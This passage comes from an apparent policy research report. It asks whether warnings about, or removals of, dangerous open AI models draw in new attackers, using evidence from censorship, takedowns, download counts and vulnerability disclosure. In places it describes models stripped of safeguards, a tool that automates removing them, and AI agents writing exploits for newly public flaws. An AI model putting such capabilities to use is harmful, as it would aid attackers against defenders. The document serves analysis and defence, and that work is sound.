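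Most attackers who want a tool search for it deliberately, so removing a model from a host's front page may greatly reduce casual visits while hardly affecting these attackers.

A community can get less attention after a ban while some of its members behave worse. In 2015 Reddit banned two communities, one known for racism and the other for abusing fat people. Activity on Reddit became less toxic, but some members moved to a rival site, Voat, where they became more toxic. Such alternative sites usually attract fewer newcomers, so it is hard to say whether the total harm rose or fell. This case also involves toxic comments, which are very different from attacks.

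Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that companies consider temporary bans, because they found no significant difference between temporary and permanent ones. But their data could only have revealed a very large difference. Their estimate for Google searches ranges from 46% lower to 135% higher after a temporary ban than after a permanent one. This evidence therefore doesn't show that hiding a model's page for a month during an investigation would reduce attention as much as deleting it.

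### When a block sends people elsewhere

On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland. In a sample of posts tagged with their location, the number of daily users in mainland China fell from about 6,370 to about 3,380. The block therefore did much of what the government presumably wanted, and there was no Streisand effect for Instagram itself.

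The 53% who stayed had to use software that gets around the national firewall, usually a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through a computer abroad. One of these programs, VPN Express, rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China the day before the block to the sixth on the day of the block.

A VPN gives access to everything behind the firewall, including sites that the government had blocked for years. The number of new Twitter accounts created in mainland China rose by more than 600% that day. Interest in the protests probably doesn't explain the increase, because Twitter use didn't jump in Hong Kong, where the protests were taking place and there was no firewall. Readers also opened blocked political pages on the Chinese-language Wikipedia about 160,000 more times than before, though that count includes readers outside China.

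Most of the new Twitter users weren't looking for politics. Almost 80% of the first ten accounts each user followed were in the arts, entertainment or sport. Within a day or two, they were mentioning Hong Kong's politics about as often as other mainland users. In this "gateway effect", people learn to get around a restriction to keep a habit, and then come across other things it had blocked. The effect doesn't depend on anger at the censor or curiosity about forbidden things.

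Gateway effects are most likely when a block is sudden and people have no good substitute. Deleting one open model out of several thousand hardly meets these conditions, because its users can keep their copies or switch to another model. A large host would come much closer to meeting them if it deleted every model that lacks safeguards on the same day. Hobbyists who had used the host out of habit might then learn to use less supervised sites, where they would also find things the large host had never allowed.

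Access alone seems to change little for people who don't already seek out censored information. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports a field experiment in China in which free access to the uncensored internet did not lead people to seek out politically sensitive information. Temporary encouragement did, and they kept seeking it after the encouragement ended. Information spread only slightly from participants to other people.

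The experiment is directly relevant to published weights because anyone can already get them. If access alone were enough to create users, a warning could add few. The experiment suggests that many people ignore what is available until something prompts them, and that a single prompt can have lasting effects. However, a warning isn't meant as encouragement, and Chen and Yang studied news and politics, not weapons. They measured what people obtained and intended to do afterwards, but not what those people actually did.

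Suppression can also backfire only if people learn of it, and that often takes an organised opposition with a reason to publicise it. Small, unnoticed obstacles can keep many people away without provoking anyone. A host that quietly stops recommending a model is therefore less likely to cause a Streisand effect than one that announces a deletion, but defenders don't hear about the danger either.

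### A warning about strong heroin

Bans and blocks are at best indirect evidence about warnings, because they are meant to restrict access, not to inform. In 2011, health officials in Vancouver issued a warning that unusually potent heroin was on sale and that fatal overdoses were increasing. *'It's more about the heroin'* (2013) reports interviews with 18 people in the city who were injecting heroin.

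Nearly all of them knew about the warning. Many said they had sought out the potent heroin, and nearly all said they had not changed the behaviour that put them at risk of an overdose. Some wanted a more intense high. Heroin in the city was expensive and varied in quality, so news of a strong batch was useful to people with little money.

The officials could hardly have left out the heroin's strength, because that was the danger. A warning about an open model that is unusually good at finding security flaws can hardly leave out that ability either.

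The interviews can't show how much of the search for strong heroin was due to the warning. There was no comparison group, and participants' memories of the warning had become mixed with other talk in the drug scene about heroin quality. Dealers also had their own sales tactics. Some of the 18 participants would probably have heard about the potent heroin within days even without the warning.

*'It's more about the heroin'* concludes that the campaign had unintended effects that increased the risk of overdose. The interviews support the narrower claim that some people sought the stronger drug after a warning about it. They don't show that the warning caused more people to overdose. They also leave out everyone who wasn't injecting heroin at the time, including people the warning may have deterred from trying it and medical staff it may have helped prepare. Similar reports about heroin warnings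 in Australia suggest that the Vancouver finding is probably not due to chance, but 18 interviews can't establish how often warnings backfire.

The people in Vancouver were also existing users who switched to a stronger product, or tried to. The closest parallel is a criminal who already uses one AI model and learns from a warning that another is better. The heroin case provides no evidence about whether a warning can turn someone with no previous interest into a user. The officials were also asking people in withdrawal and poverty to protect themselves, while a warning about a dangerous model is mostly for people who want protection from others. The failure to change heroin users' habits therefore doesn't imply that a hospital would ignore advice to patch its computers.

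Where a warning appears may matter as much as what it contains. Reddit sometimes "quarantines" a community instead of banning it. It then requires visitors to log in, shows them a warning on the community's front page, and removes the community from its search results. According to earlier research that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues review, quarantined communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers in particular, but there was no lasting decline in racism and misogyny among the remaining members.

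This evidence can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the hiding. But a warning that only a page's visitors can see doesn't tell anyone else that the page exists, so it advertises the page much less than a press release would. A host could treat a model's page the same way. However, most defenders never visit the page, so a warning there would do little to help them prepare.

### From curiosity to harm

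None of these studies measured harm to other people. Google searches and Wikipedia views show that people looked something up, while library loans and book sales show that they obtained it. In the Instagram case, the VPN downloads show that people obtained a tool, and the page views show that they looked at pages the tool let them reach. The heroin users described seeking the drug and the risks they took with it, but nobody counted overdoses. Research on how the media report suicide methods does count deaths, but the person harmed is the one who acts on the information.

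A figure like 12% measures an increase in readers, so it can't be used directly as the newcomer share in the break-even rule, which covers only attackers. Suppose that 100,000 people download a model in a month, that 200 of them are attackers (both numbers are invented), and that publicity adds 12% more downloads, or 12,000. If attackers are as common among the new people as among the old ones, 24 of the new people are attackers and the newcomer share is also 12%, which would cancel a defensive gain of more than 10%. If most of the new people are just curious and attackers are only a tenth as common among them, there are two or three new attackers and the newcomer share is about 1%.

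Total downloads can also understate a warning's effect on attackers, who may pay more attention to it than other people do, as the heroin users did with news about potency. If 40 new attackers downloaded the model and nobody else reacted, the newcomer share would be 20%, but total downloads would rise by only 0.04%, too little to notice in a download count.

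## What happened to attention when AI models were removed or exposed?

For eight well-known removals of AI models between 2019 and 2026, there seems to be no published download count that covers both the model and its copies before and after the removal. Because hosts count downloads, AI models should be easier to study than library books or banned influencers.

| Case | Who objected | What was done | When copies appeared | Count before and after |
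|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude, June 2019 | Journalists and campaigners | Its maker withdrew it | Within days | None |
| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | AI researchers | The host blocked downloads | Within weeks | Over 1,000 downloads before, none after |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Its developer, Meta | Meta sent takedown requests after a leak | Before the requests | None |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Nobody in public | Its developers withdrew it | Within days | None |
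| Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | Nobody in public at the time | Its publisher deleted it | Within days | Shares of downloads for two copies, no matching figure from before |
| Models of real people on Civitai, May 2025 | Payment processors | The site banned and deleted them | Before the deletion | Over 50,000 models deleted and over 5,000 found elsewhere, no downloads |
| VibeVoice, September 2025 | Its developer, Microsoft | Microsoft disabled it | Within days | None |
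| A model marketed for cyberattacks, October 2026 | Unknown | The host took it down | Unknown | None |

Copies stayed available in at least seven of the eight cases, but that doesn't show that removing the models led more people to obtain them.

DeepNude was an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. Its maker took it offline a day after the news site Motherboard wrote about it, saying he had expected a few sales a month and couldn't control the traffic. The traffic is the clearest sign of an attention spike in the eight cases. Press exposure must have caused it, because it came before the removal. Nobody knows how many people went on to use copies of the app.

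GPT-4chan is the only case with a download figure from before the removal. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained this language model on posts from a forum known for racist abuse, then used it to post there thousands of times. After AI researchers protested, Hugging Face, the largest host of open-weight models, restricted downloads and then blocked them. According to press reports at the time, the model was downloaded over 1,000 times before the block. The page could not be used to measure later demand, and nobody totaled the downloads of copies.

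In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone leaked the weights through a file-sharing network that keeps no central count of downloads. Meta's takedown requests drew some attention to the leak, but the model's launch had made news only weeks earlier. Without download figures, nobody can tell how much the requests added to the interest the launch had already created.

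Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM-2 within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the model uploaded it again, and journalists then told a wider audience that an untested model was in circulation. Much the same happened with VibeVoice, a speech model that Microsoft disabled because people had used it in ways the company hadn't intended.

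The best data is on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that Runway deleted from Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a reason. Eight months earlier, Stanford researchers had reported images of child sexual abuse in the dataset behind it. Others immediately uploaded copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) ranks the models created in the following year by their share of downloads. Two of the copies had 2.4% and 1.1%, together more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made headlines worldwide in January 2025.

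Downloads of the two copies probably reflect mostly existing use that carried over, rather than a large Streisand effect. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was already among the most widely used image models, and many programs fetched it automatically from Runway's page. When the page disappeared, their maintainers had to point them to a copy. The two copies' 3.5% of downloads could therefore mean the model had more users than before, the same number or fewer.

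### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a website for sharing image models and adapters, which are small files that make a general image model reproduce a particular style, object or person. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, surveyed 221,304 files on the site and found that 33,804 of them, about 15%, were adapters that imitated real people. The number was growing fast. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), which searched for files that their makers had labelled "Celebrity", found that users uploaded almost 2,400 new ones in December 2024. The label was not limited to famous people, since one of those imitated had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

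404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* gives the order of events in 2025. Early in May, Civitai indicated that pressure from payment processors would force it to change its rules, and users began to organise an archive on Discord, a chat service. Later that month, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people and gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it deleted the models. The archiving then sped up. Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 of these models.

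404 Media later found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The archivists' chat group had hundreds of members who were still finding and reuploading deleted models, and some shared a program that did this in batches.

About one in ten of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on that one host. The true share may be higher, because 404 Media found the copies through the archivists' index and would have missed any outside it. But 5,000 models is only about two months of new uploads at the December 2024 rate. If the ban stopped most new uploads, it may have prevented more models than the archivists saved. Checking this would require a count of new models of real people across all hosts after the ban, which nobody has published.

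### Notice, ban or press coverage?

The copying began before Civitai had deleted anything and sped up when the ban was announced, so notice of the ban best explains how it started. The deletion seems to have kept it going, since members were still looking for lost models afterwards. 404 Media's article can't have caused the 5,000 re-uploads it reported. Its earlier reporting on Civitai may have contributed indirectly, if it helped alarm the payment processors, but how much is unknown.

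Copies of a deleted model can appear even without advance notice. Runway gave none before deleting Stable Diffusion 1.5, and copies were up within days because a great many people already had the file. Most of Civitai's 50,000 models were much more obscure. If only a handful of people have a file and they don't expect to lose access to the original, perhaps none of them will think to upload it elsewhere. Advance notice gave the archivists time to collect models they had no personal use for. A host that deletes thousands of little-known models without warning would probably leave fewer copies behind, but its users would have no chance to object to mistakes.

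A second dataset also seems to suggest that notice matters. For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for purposes that the hosts' rules prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, a few weeks before it banned models of real people. The next day, a site that archives models from other hosts added a large batch from Civitai. Wang and colleagues report the batch's size only as a percentage, but their other figures imply that it included at least 580 of the models they collected.

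They describe this as a migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers chose to publish. Their numbers fit copying better. Civitai gained 451 new models of this kind in April and 446 in May, so developers had hardly stopped using it. The batch also arrived in one day, so it could be the work of a few archivists. Just 424 accounts had uploaded all 3,820 files that the archive links to on Hugging Face. The archive might also have already planned a large import for that week, which would make the date a coincidence.

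By May 2026, Civitai had removed 997 models that people could still get from the archive. Wang and colleagues report this as 11.99% of the 8,318 models they found there. The 997 models are about 4% of their whole collection, in which they count copies on different hosts separately.

They also report that models in the archive averaged about 23,000 downloads, compared with about 1,500 on Civitai. This difference does not establish a Streisand effect, in which banning a model makes it more popular. Archivists may prefer models that are already popular, and the archive may repeat download counts from the other hosts it indexes. One model with 19 million downloads also accounts for about a tenth of the archive's total. Showing a Streisand effect would require following the same model before and after its ban.

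Copies can also survive and still get less attention. The archivists gave the re-uploaded models generic names like "Test model", so users couldn't find them on Hugging Face by searching for a celebrity and had to know about the separate index. Wang and colleagues found that about 80% of the repositories behind the archive they studied had no description or an empty one. This hid the files from people who were merely browsing, and probably from moderators too. Civitai's ban may therefore have reduced casual use considerably while barely affecting anyone determined enough to find the index, but no download figures exist to test this.

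### Press exposure and partial removals

When journalists expose harmful models, the host often removes only some of them. In 2025, 404 Media and the publication Transformer reported that Hugging Face hosted hundreds of tools for making fake pornography of female celebrities, and the company removed some in response. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that many others remained. Most of the users Transformer had identified the year before still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone.

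Neither round of coverage came with before-and-after download figures. A partial removal like this would let researchers compare models the host removed, models the press exposed but the host kept, and models nobody mentioned. If downloads rose only for the exposed models that the host kept, exposure would be the likely cause. Transformer withheld most of the targets' names and sent the links to Hugging Face privately, so its June article probably did little to help users find particular tools.

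The most recent case in the table is also the closest to the main question. Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that was advertised for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, asked why Hugging Face had removed this model but kept others advertised for the same purpose, and got no answer. The uploader still had several models on the site that were advertised as having no restrictions, and had updated one within days of the article.

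Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without safeguards doesn't necessarily have that purpose. This uploader had openly stated such a purpose, which may explain the removal. The distinction also limits how much the removal could have affected attention, because visitors to the missing page could find close substitutes on the same site, some from the same person. Downloads of those substitutes might have risen even without any new attackers, and nobody has published those download counts either.

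### How many criminals already used such models?

The break-even rule compares newcomers with the attackers who would have used a model anyway. NPR's story brought models without safeguards to a national audience in May 2026, so those attackers would be the criminals who were using such models before then, and no study has counted them.

The most detailed evidence is in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which used data up to July 2025. Of the 188 AI applications it examined from online directories, 52 ran on models without safeguards. A search of GitHub, a site for sharing code, found another 229 applications. Many in both groups offered erotic role-play or uncensored chat, and some helped with hacking or wrote malicious code. Three underground forums had 32 listings related to models without safeguards.

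These counts of services and listings don't show how many criminals were involved, because one criminal can post several listings and many can read the same one. One service in the study, a companion chatbot, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, but they were not necessarily offenders.

The effect of a warning depends heavily on how many criminals already use these models. Suppose press coverage brought in 100 new attackers. If 200 criminals were already using the models, the newcomers would increase the total by 50%, and the coverage would have to cut attackers' success rate by a third to break even. If 10,000 were already using them, the increase would be 1%, and almost any benefit to defenders would outweigh it. The published evidence is compatible with both figures.

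It does show that criminals didn't need the 2026 coverage to find these models. One of the earliest models on the study's list reportedly powered WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals advertised on underground forums in 2023. Experienced forum users were also teaching newer ones to build cheap alternatives to such products.

The number of models was also rising before the press covered them. A tool that automates the removal of safeguards had been gaining popularity since February 2026, according to research that WXXI News cited in its version of the NPR story. ThreatDown's monthly counts of new models peaked in April, a month before the story, and then fell. This is evidence against a large, immediate effect of the coverage on uploads, although uploads measure how many people make such models, not how many use them. Anyone who compared autumn 2026 with autumn 2025 would find a large increase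 and might wrongly attribute all of it to the press.

### How to test for a spike

To test whether a warning, a removal or an article caused a spike in attention, researchers need weekly download counts, an estimate of what would have happened without the event, and a comparison group of similar models that nobody named or removed.

The estimate can't simply be last week's figure, because downloads of a new model usually jump at release and then decline. An analyst would average the model's downloads over several weeks before the event and adjust that baseline by the change in the comparison models:

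expected downloads = baseline × (comparison models' downloads this week / their average before the event)

The excess is the difference between actual and expected downloads. As an invented example, suppose a model had 1,000 downloads a week before a warning named it, and downloads of similar models fell by 10% over the following month. Its expected downloads without the warning would then be about 900 a week.

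| Week after the warning | Actual downloads | Expected downloads | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,350 | 900 | 450 |
| 3 | 990 | 900 | 90 |
| 4 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

Downloads nearly doubled in the first week, but the spike then halved and was gone by the fourth week. Over the four weeks, the model had 1,440 more downloads than it would have had otherwise, an increase of 40%.

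If downloads in the following weeks fell a total of 1,000 below the expected level, most of the people in the spike had probably just downloaded the model earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lasting increase would be 440 downloads. If downloads stayed above the expected level for months, the warning had probably brought the model a new audience.

A rise of 40% could also be chance. To check, the analyst can run the same calculation for comparison models as if someone had warned about each of them in the same week. If one in five shows a rise at least as large, the original rise is only weak evidence that the warning drew attention to the model.

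Choosing the comparison models is the hardest part. The best matches are models of similar size, age and popularity that also lack safeguards, but a warning about one such model may lead people to try the others. Their downloads would then rise too, and the calculation would understate the warning's effect. A second comparison group of equally popular models unconnected to the danger would help reveal this.

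Measuring attention after a removal takes a further step, because the original model's download counter stops when its page is taken down. The analyst has to add up the downloads of every copy and compare the total with downloads of the original and any existing copies before the removal. Counting only new copies would always show an increase, because they start from zero.

### Data that already exist

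Much of this analysis relies on the public dataset released with *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which gives weekly downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. These are fewer than half of the models on the site but account for 97.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face counted at most one download of each model per user per day, which removes many of the repeats that distort its public counts.

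Four of the eight cases fall within that period and involve Hugging Face: GPT-4chan, WizardLM-2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the Civitai models that users re-uploaded to Hugging Face. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an analyst could compare the copies' combined weekly downloads with those of Runway's original in the summer of 2024, if the dataset still has the record of the deleted page. That would show whether the copies' 3.5% reflected growth in downloads or a continuation of the original's level.

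The data cover the other cases less well. DeepNude came too early and was never on the site, the leaked LLaMA weights spread mostly by file-sharing, and Microsoft disabled VibeVoice just after the dataset ends. All the 2026 warnings and press stories that this question is mostly about also came after the dataset ends.

The dataset also leaves out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This hardly affects the overall count, but it removes the obscure models that a warning could promote most, if the evidence from banned books applies to AI models. A model that passed 200 downloads after a warning would be included, but one that rose from 20 to 120 would be missing despite its sixfold growth. Many of the Civitai copies may be missing for the same reason. Others are in shared repositories, about a third of which hold over 100 files, so a repository's download count doesn't identify whose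 likeness people were downloading.

Automatic downloads also distort the counts. One program for running language models downloads a small, outdated model every time its developers test their code, though hardly anyone uses that model. To limit such distortions, *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts downloads in its main analysis only during a model's first year. This rule could hide a spike in downloads after a warning about an older model. The unfiltered weekly history would be better for detecting spikes, with a check for programs that download the model at a steady rate.

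*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses the data to track which countries, companies and models get most of the downloads, but doesn't test the effect of removals or warnings. The studies of Civitai and of models without safeguards don't test it either. It is unclear whether anyone else has.

### When the counter itself is wrong

In May 2026 a repository that imitated a new OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. It had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). It contained a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows computers. The security company HiddenLayer discovered the repository and, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), urged anyone who had run the files to take action. Hugging Face disabled access to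 the repository.

The downloads averaged nearly four a second. HiddenLayer thought the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look trustworthy, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. That is likely, although nobody has published the number of genuine downloads. Fadilpašić nevertheless wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the attackers had distributed the malware to more than 240,000 computers. Even if every download had been real, the program did nothing until someone ran it.

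The ratio of downloads to likes wouldn't have exposed the fraud. The fake repository had about 370 downloads per like, far fewer than the average of over 2,000 for the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. An analyst would need to know where the downloads came from, which only the host can see.

A spike in downloads after a warning can be hard to trust, because someone who profits from a dangerous model could inflate its download count just after a government names it, to attract users while people are searching. The rise would look exactly like a Streisand effect. Hugging Face's limit of one download per user a day would stop someone from inflating the count with a single computer, but not necessarily with thousands of them.

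A person who downloads a dangerous model can also be its victim. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with similar malicious code, including one whose name described the model as uncensored. If a warning leads curious people to search for models without safeguards, some may download malware instead, and a download counter would count them the same way as attackers.

Download counts can show whether attention to a model rose or fell, but finding out whether misuse changed requires observing what people do with the model. Someone can download it without using it in an attack, and an attacker can use a copy that no host counted.

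The non-profit AI Forensics came closer to doing that in the summer of 2026. It set up an image-editing tool on Hugging Face that collected requests without producing any pictures. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the tool received 1,081 requests within a week, although nothing about it advertised sexual uses. About 73% of the requests were sexual, and 6.7% of those targeted a minor. The figures count requests rather than people and come from a single tool, but they show what users were trying to do. AI Forensics collected them before the press covered the findings in July. Running the tool for another week after the coverage would have shown whether such requests had become more common, but no later count has been published.

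## Do attacks rise after public security advisories?

Software security is the main field where researchers have counted attacks, not just attention, around public warnings. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, or "exploit", to steal data or take control of a computer. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, but only on computers where someone installs it. An advisory is a public notice that names the affected software, describes the flaw and usually links to a patch.

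Attackers respond to advisories, sometimes within days, but it is less clear that advisories increase the total number of attacks. The study that comes closest to weighing both sides found that immediate public disclosure made attacks start and end sooner but left the total about the same.

### Attacks on decoy computers

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) measured attacks using 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. The study counted attempts to exploit each of 328 flaws, picked at random from a public database, during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. At any given time, a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched.

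They report that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day and that patching a published flaw removed 0.48 a day. They estimated this by comparing changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on secret or patched ones.

Neither number is consistent with the averages in the same paper. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but this was entered in the calculation as a rise of 1.96. Correcting that sign and a few smaller errors reduces the effect of publishing to about 0.27 and the effect of patching to almost nothing. The 0.27 depends on a drop in attacks on secret flaws, from 2.38 a day in the first period to 0.11 in the second. The 2.38 has a standard error of 2.22, so it may reflect a burst of attacks on one or two flaws.

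Arora and colleagues also ran regressions, which gave conflicting results. One compares each flaw only with itself and suggests that publishing adds 0.11 attacks a day and that a later patch adds another 0.17. Another also accounts for the time since publication and suggests that patching a published flaw greatly reduces attacks. It predicts about 35 attacks a day on each machine a year after a flaw is published without a patch, but they recorded an average of 0.45 for such flaws.

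Their data on timing are easier to interpret. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but 16 days after if a patch was released at the same time. They infer that patches help attackers, who can study what changed. But only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks. Honeypots also record attempts rather than damage, and they miss attackers who choose a particular victim. The study is therefore weak evidence that publication increases attacks, though *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites it for that claim.

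### Flaws that a few attackers already knew

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw before the public knows about it. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) looked for such attacks in records from 11 million Windows computers that ran Symantec's security software. They started from publicly disclosed flaws, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched the records for the earliest copy of each file. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days.

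After disclosure, the number of attacks at least doubled in every case and rose by a factor of up to 100,000, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation*.

Such large multiples are possible because the starting numbers were tiny. Before disclosure, attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. An unknown flaw could sell for as much as $500,000, and buyers sometimes paid in instalments that stopped once the flaw was patched, so the few people who knew of such a flaw had good reason to use it sparingly. Disclosure removed that reason and made the flaw known to everyone else.

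Part of the rise may come from a change in what the researchers counted. Before disclosure they counted downloads of the malicious files, and afterwards they counted detections by antivirus software, which is much better at finding an attack once antivirus companies know about the flaw. Better detection is unlikely to explain a several-thousand-fold rise, but it makes the exact multiples unreliable. The researchers also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret.

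Bilge and Dumitras also found that, among flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure, 42% were first attacked within 30 days. They did not measure how quickly people installed patches, so their study doesn't show whether faster patching makes up for the additional attacks.

### Telling everyone at once or the software's maker first

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared full disclosure, where the person who finds a flaw tells everyone immediately, with limited disclosure, where that person first tells the software's maker or security companies and the public learns later. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a seminar summary by Bhattacharya.

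With full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. They also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra explain that attackers abandon a flaw when it stops working, so the attacks' earlier end suggests that defenders protected themselves earlier.

That is plausible, but the alerts recorded attacks, not patches. Attackers might also have moved on because other attackers had already taken over the vulnerable computers. The people who found the flaws chose how to disclose them, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways. The same number of attempts may also do more harm if it reaches more firms, because more of those firms will probably have weak defences. Ransbotham and Mitra warn that poorer and less sophisticated groups may suffer more of the harm.

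Both groups of flaws eventually became public, so the study shows what happens when the public learns of a flaw earlier rather than later. It can't show what would happen if the public never learned of it.

The evidence that disclosure helps defenders is more direct. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* used records from a CERT and a security website and found that disclosure makes software companies release patches sooner, but those patches still have to reach the people who need them.

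### How AI has changed the timing

Attackers ignore most advisories. Google's threat analysts saw attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) estimated the share at about 15%, and lower for recent flaws. The two estimates use different data, and flaws disclosed in 2026 have had less time to attract attackers.

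The number of exploited flaws is nevertheless rising. Google's analysts counted 127 in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase from about 11 a month to about 18. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, and exploited flaws that were already public rose from about 3 to about 7. The analysts say it is possible that attackers are using AI to turn patches and advisories into working attacks. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, as the number published rose from about 4,000 a month to about 7,600 over the same period.

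Attackers can now exploit a newly disclosed flaw within days. After an AI research agent found a flaw in a remote-access product, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups had begun exploiting it by the seventh day. These groups count as newcomers here because they began after the disclosure, although they were exploiting a software flaw rather than using a dangerous AI model.

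In another case, one person directed a few hundred AI agents against a widely used print-management program on 31 August 2026. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had been public for four days, and the campaign compromised 395 organisations, about half of them schools. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a venture capital firm's newsletter, reports that the agents used a cheap open-weight model. Dangerous open models can therefore make ordinary security advisories riskier to publish, because more people can exploit the flaws they describe before defenders install the patch.

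Leaving technical details out of an advisory may no longer delay attackers much. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a working exploit when he had only a rough idea of the flaw, though this is one person's experience.

Companies have also published average times for attackers and defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports figures for attackers from the security company Rapid7, and Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reports figures for attackers from a website called the Zero Day Clock. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports figures for defenders from the security company Synack, and The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*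 reports figures for defenders from Verizon.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to listing as exploited, median (Rapid7) | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Publication to listing as exploited, mean (Rapid7) | 61 days | 28.5 days |
| Time to exploitation, mean (Zero Day Clock) | Nearly a year in 2021 | Just over a day in 2026 |
| Time to fix a flaw, mean (Synack) | 63 days in 2024 | 38 days in 2025 |
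| Time to finish patching, median (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |

The Zero Day Clock's figure exaggerates the change. It counts only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so its average for 2026 leaves out flaws from that year that will be exploited later. Those slower cases will raise the average when they are added. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* avoids this problem by following every flaw for the same length of time after publication.

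The same website reports that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used before disclosure rose from 31% to 73% in five years. Google's monthly averages imply that this share fell from about 76% in 2025 to about 62% in 2026. The sources disagree about whether the share is rising or falling, but in both, attackers now use most exploited flaws before disclosure. An advisory can't have caused the first attacks on those flaws, though it may have brought more attackers later.

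Whether attacks begin before or after a flaw is published also depends on the product. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* examined the firms in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. Among the exploited flaws in these firms' products, attackers were already using more than half when the flaws became public. For Chinese products, mostly routers and cameras, the share was a quarter, and the first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication.

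### The US catalogue of exploited flaws

Since 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It had over 1,200 entries by March 2026, according to *KEVGraph* (2026). Each entry names the product, briefly describes the flaw and sets a deadline for federal agencies to fix it. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) reports that agencies typically get two to three weeks, and that CISA lists a flaw only if there is a clear remedy.

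This catalogue resembles a warning about a dangerous open model more closely than an ordinary advisory does. It lists which of tens of thousands of flaws work for attackers, much as a government assessment can single out the most capable of several thousand open models.

It is unclear whether anyone has measured attacks before and after CISA lists a flaw. A simple comparison would mislead, because CISA lists a flaw only after attacks have begun, and attacks that are already spreading may keep increasing regardless of the listing. The dates in catalogues and advisories are also unreliable. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) points out that a catalogue may list a flaw days after attacks began, with nothing in the record to show the delay. For one flaw from 2026, the disclosure date came from a 2024 advisory that was later updated, so the time to a patch was calculated as 744 days instead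 of 21.

A better test would use decoy computers to compare attacks on newly listed flaws with attacks on similar flaws that CISA listed several weeks later. If listing attracts attackers, attacks on the newly listed flaws should rise before attacks on the others.

Listing probably makes federal agencies patch faster, since they have to meet the deadline. Its effect on other organisations is less clear, because Synack's figures show fixes getting quicker while Verizon's show patching getting slower. Synack's customers pay for security testing, so they may be more careful than most. As reported, neither company's figures separate listed flaws from unlisted ones.

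### How a dangerous model differs from a flaw

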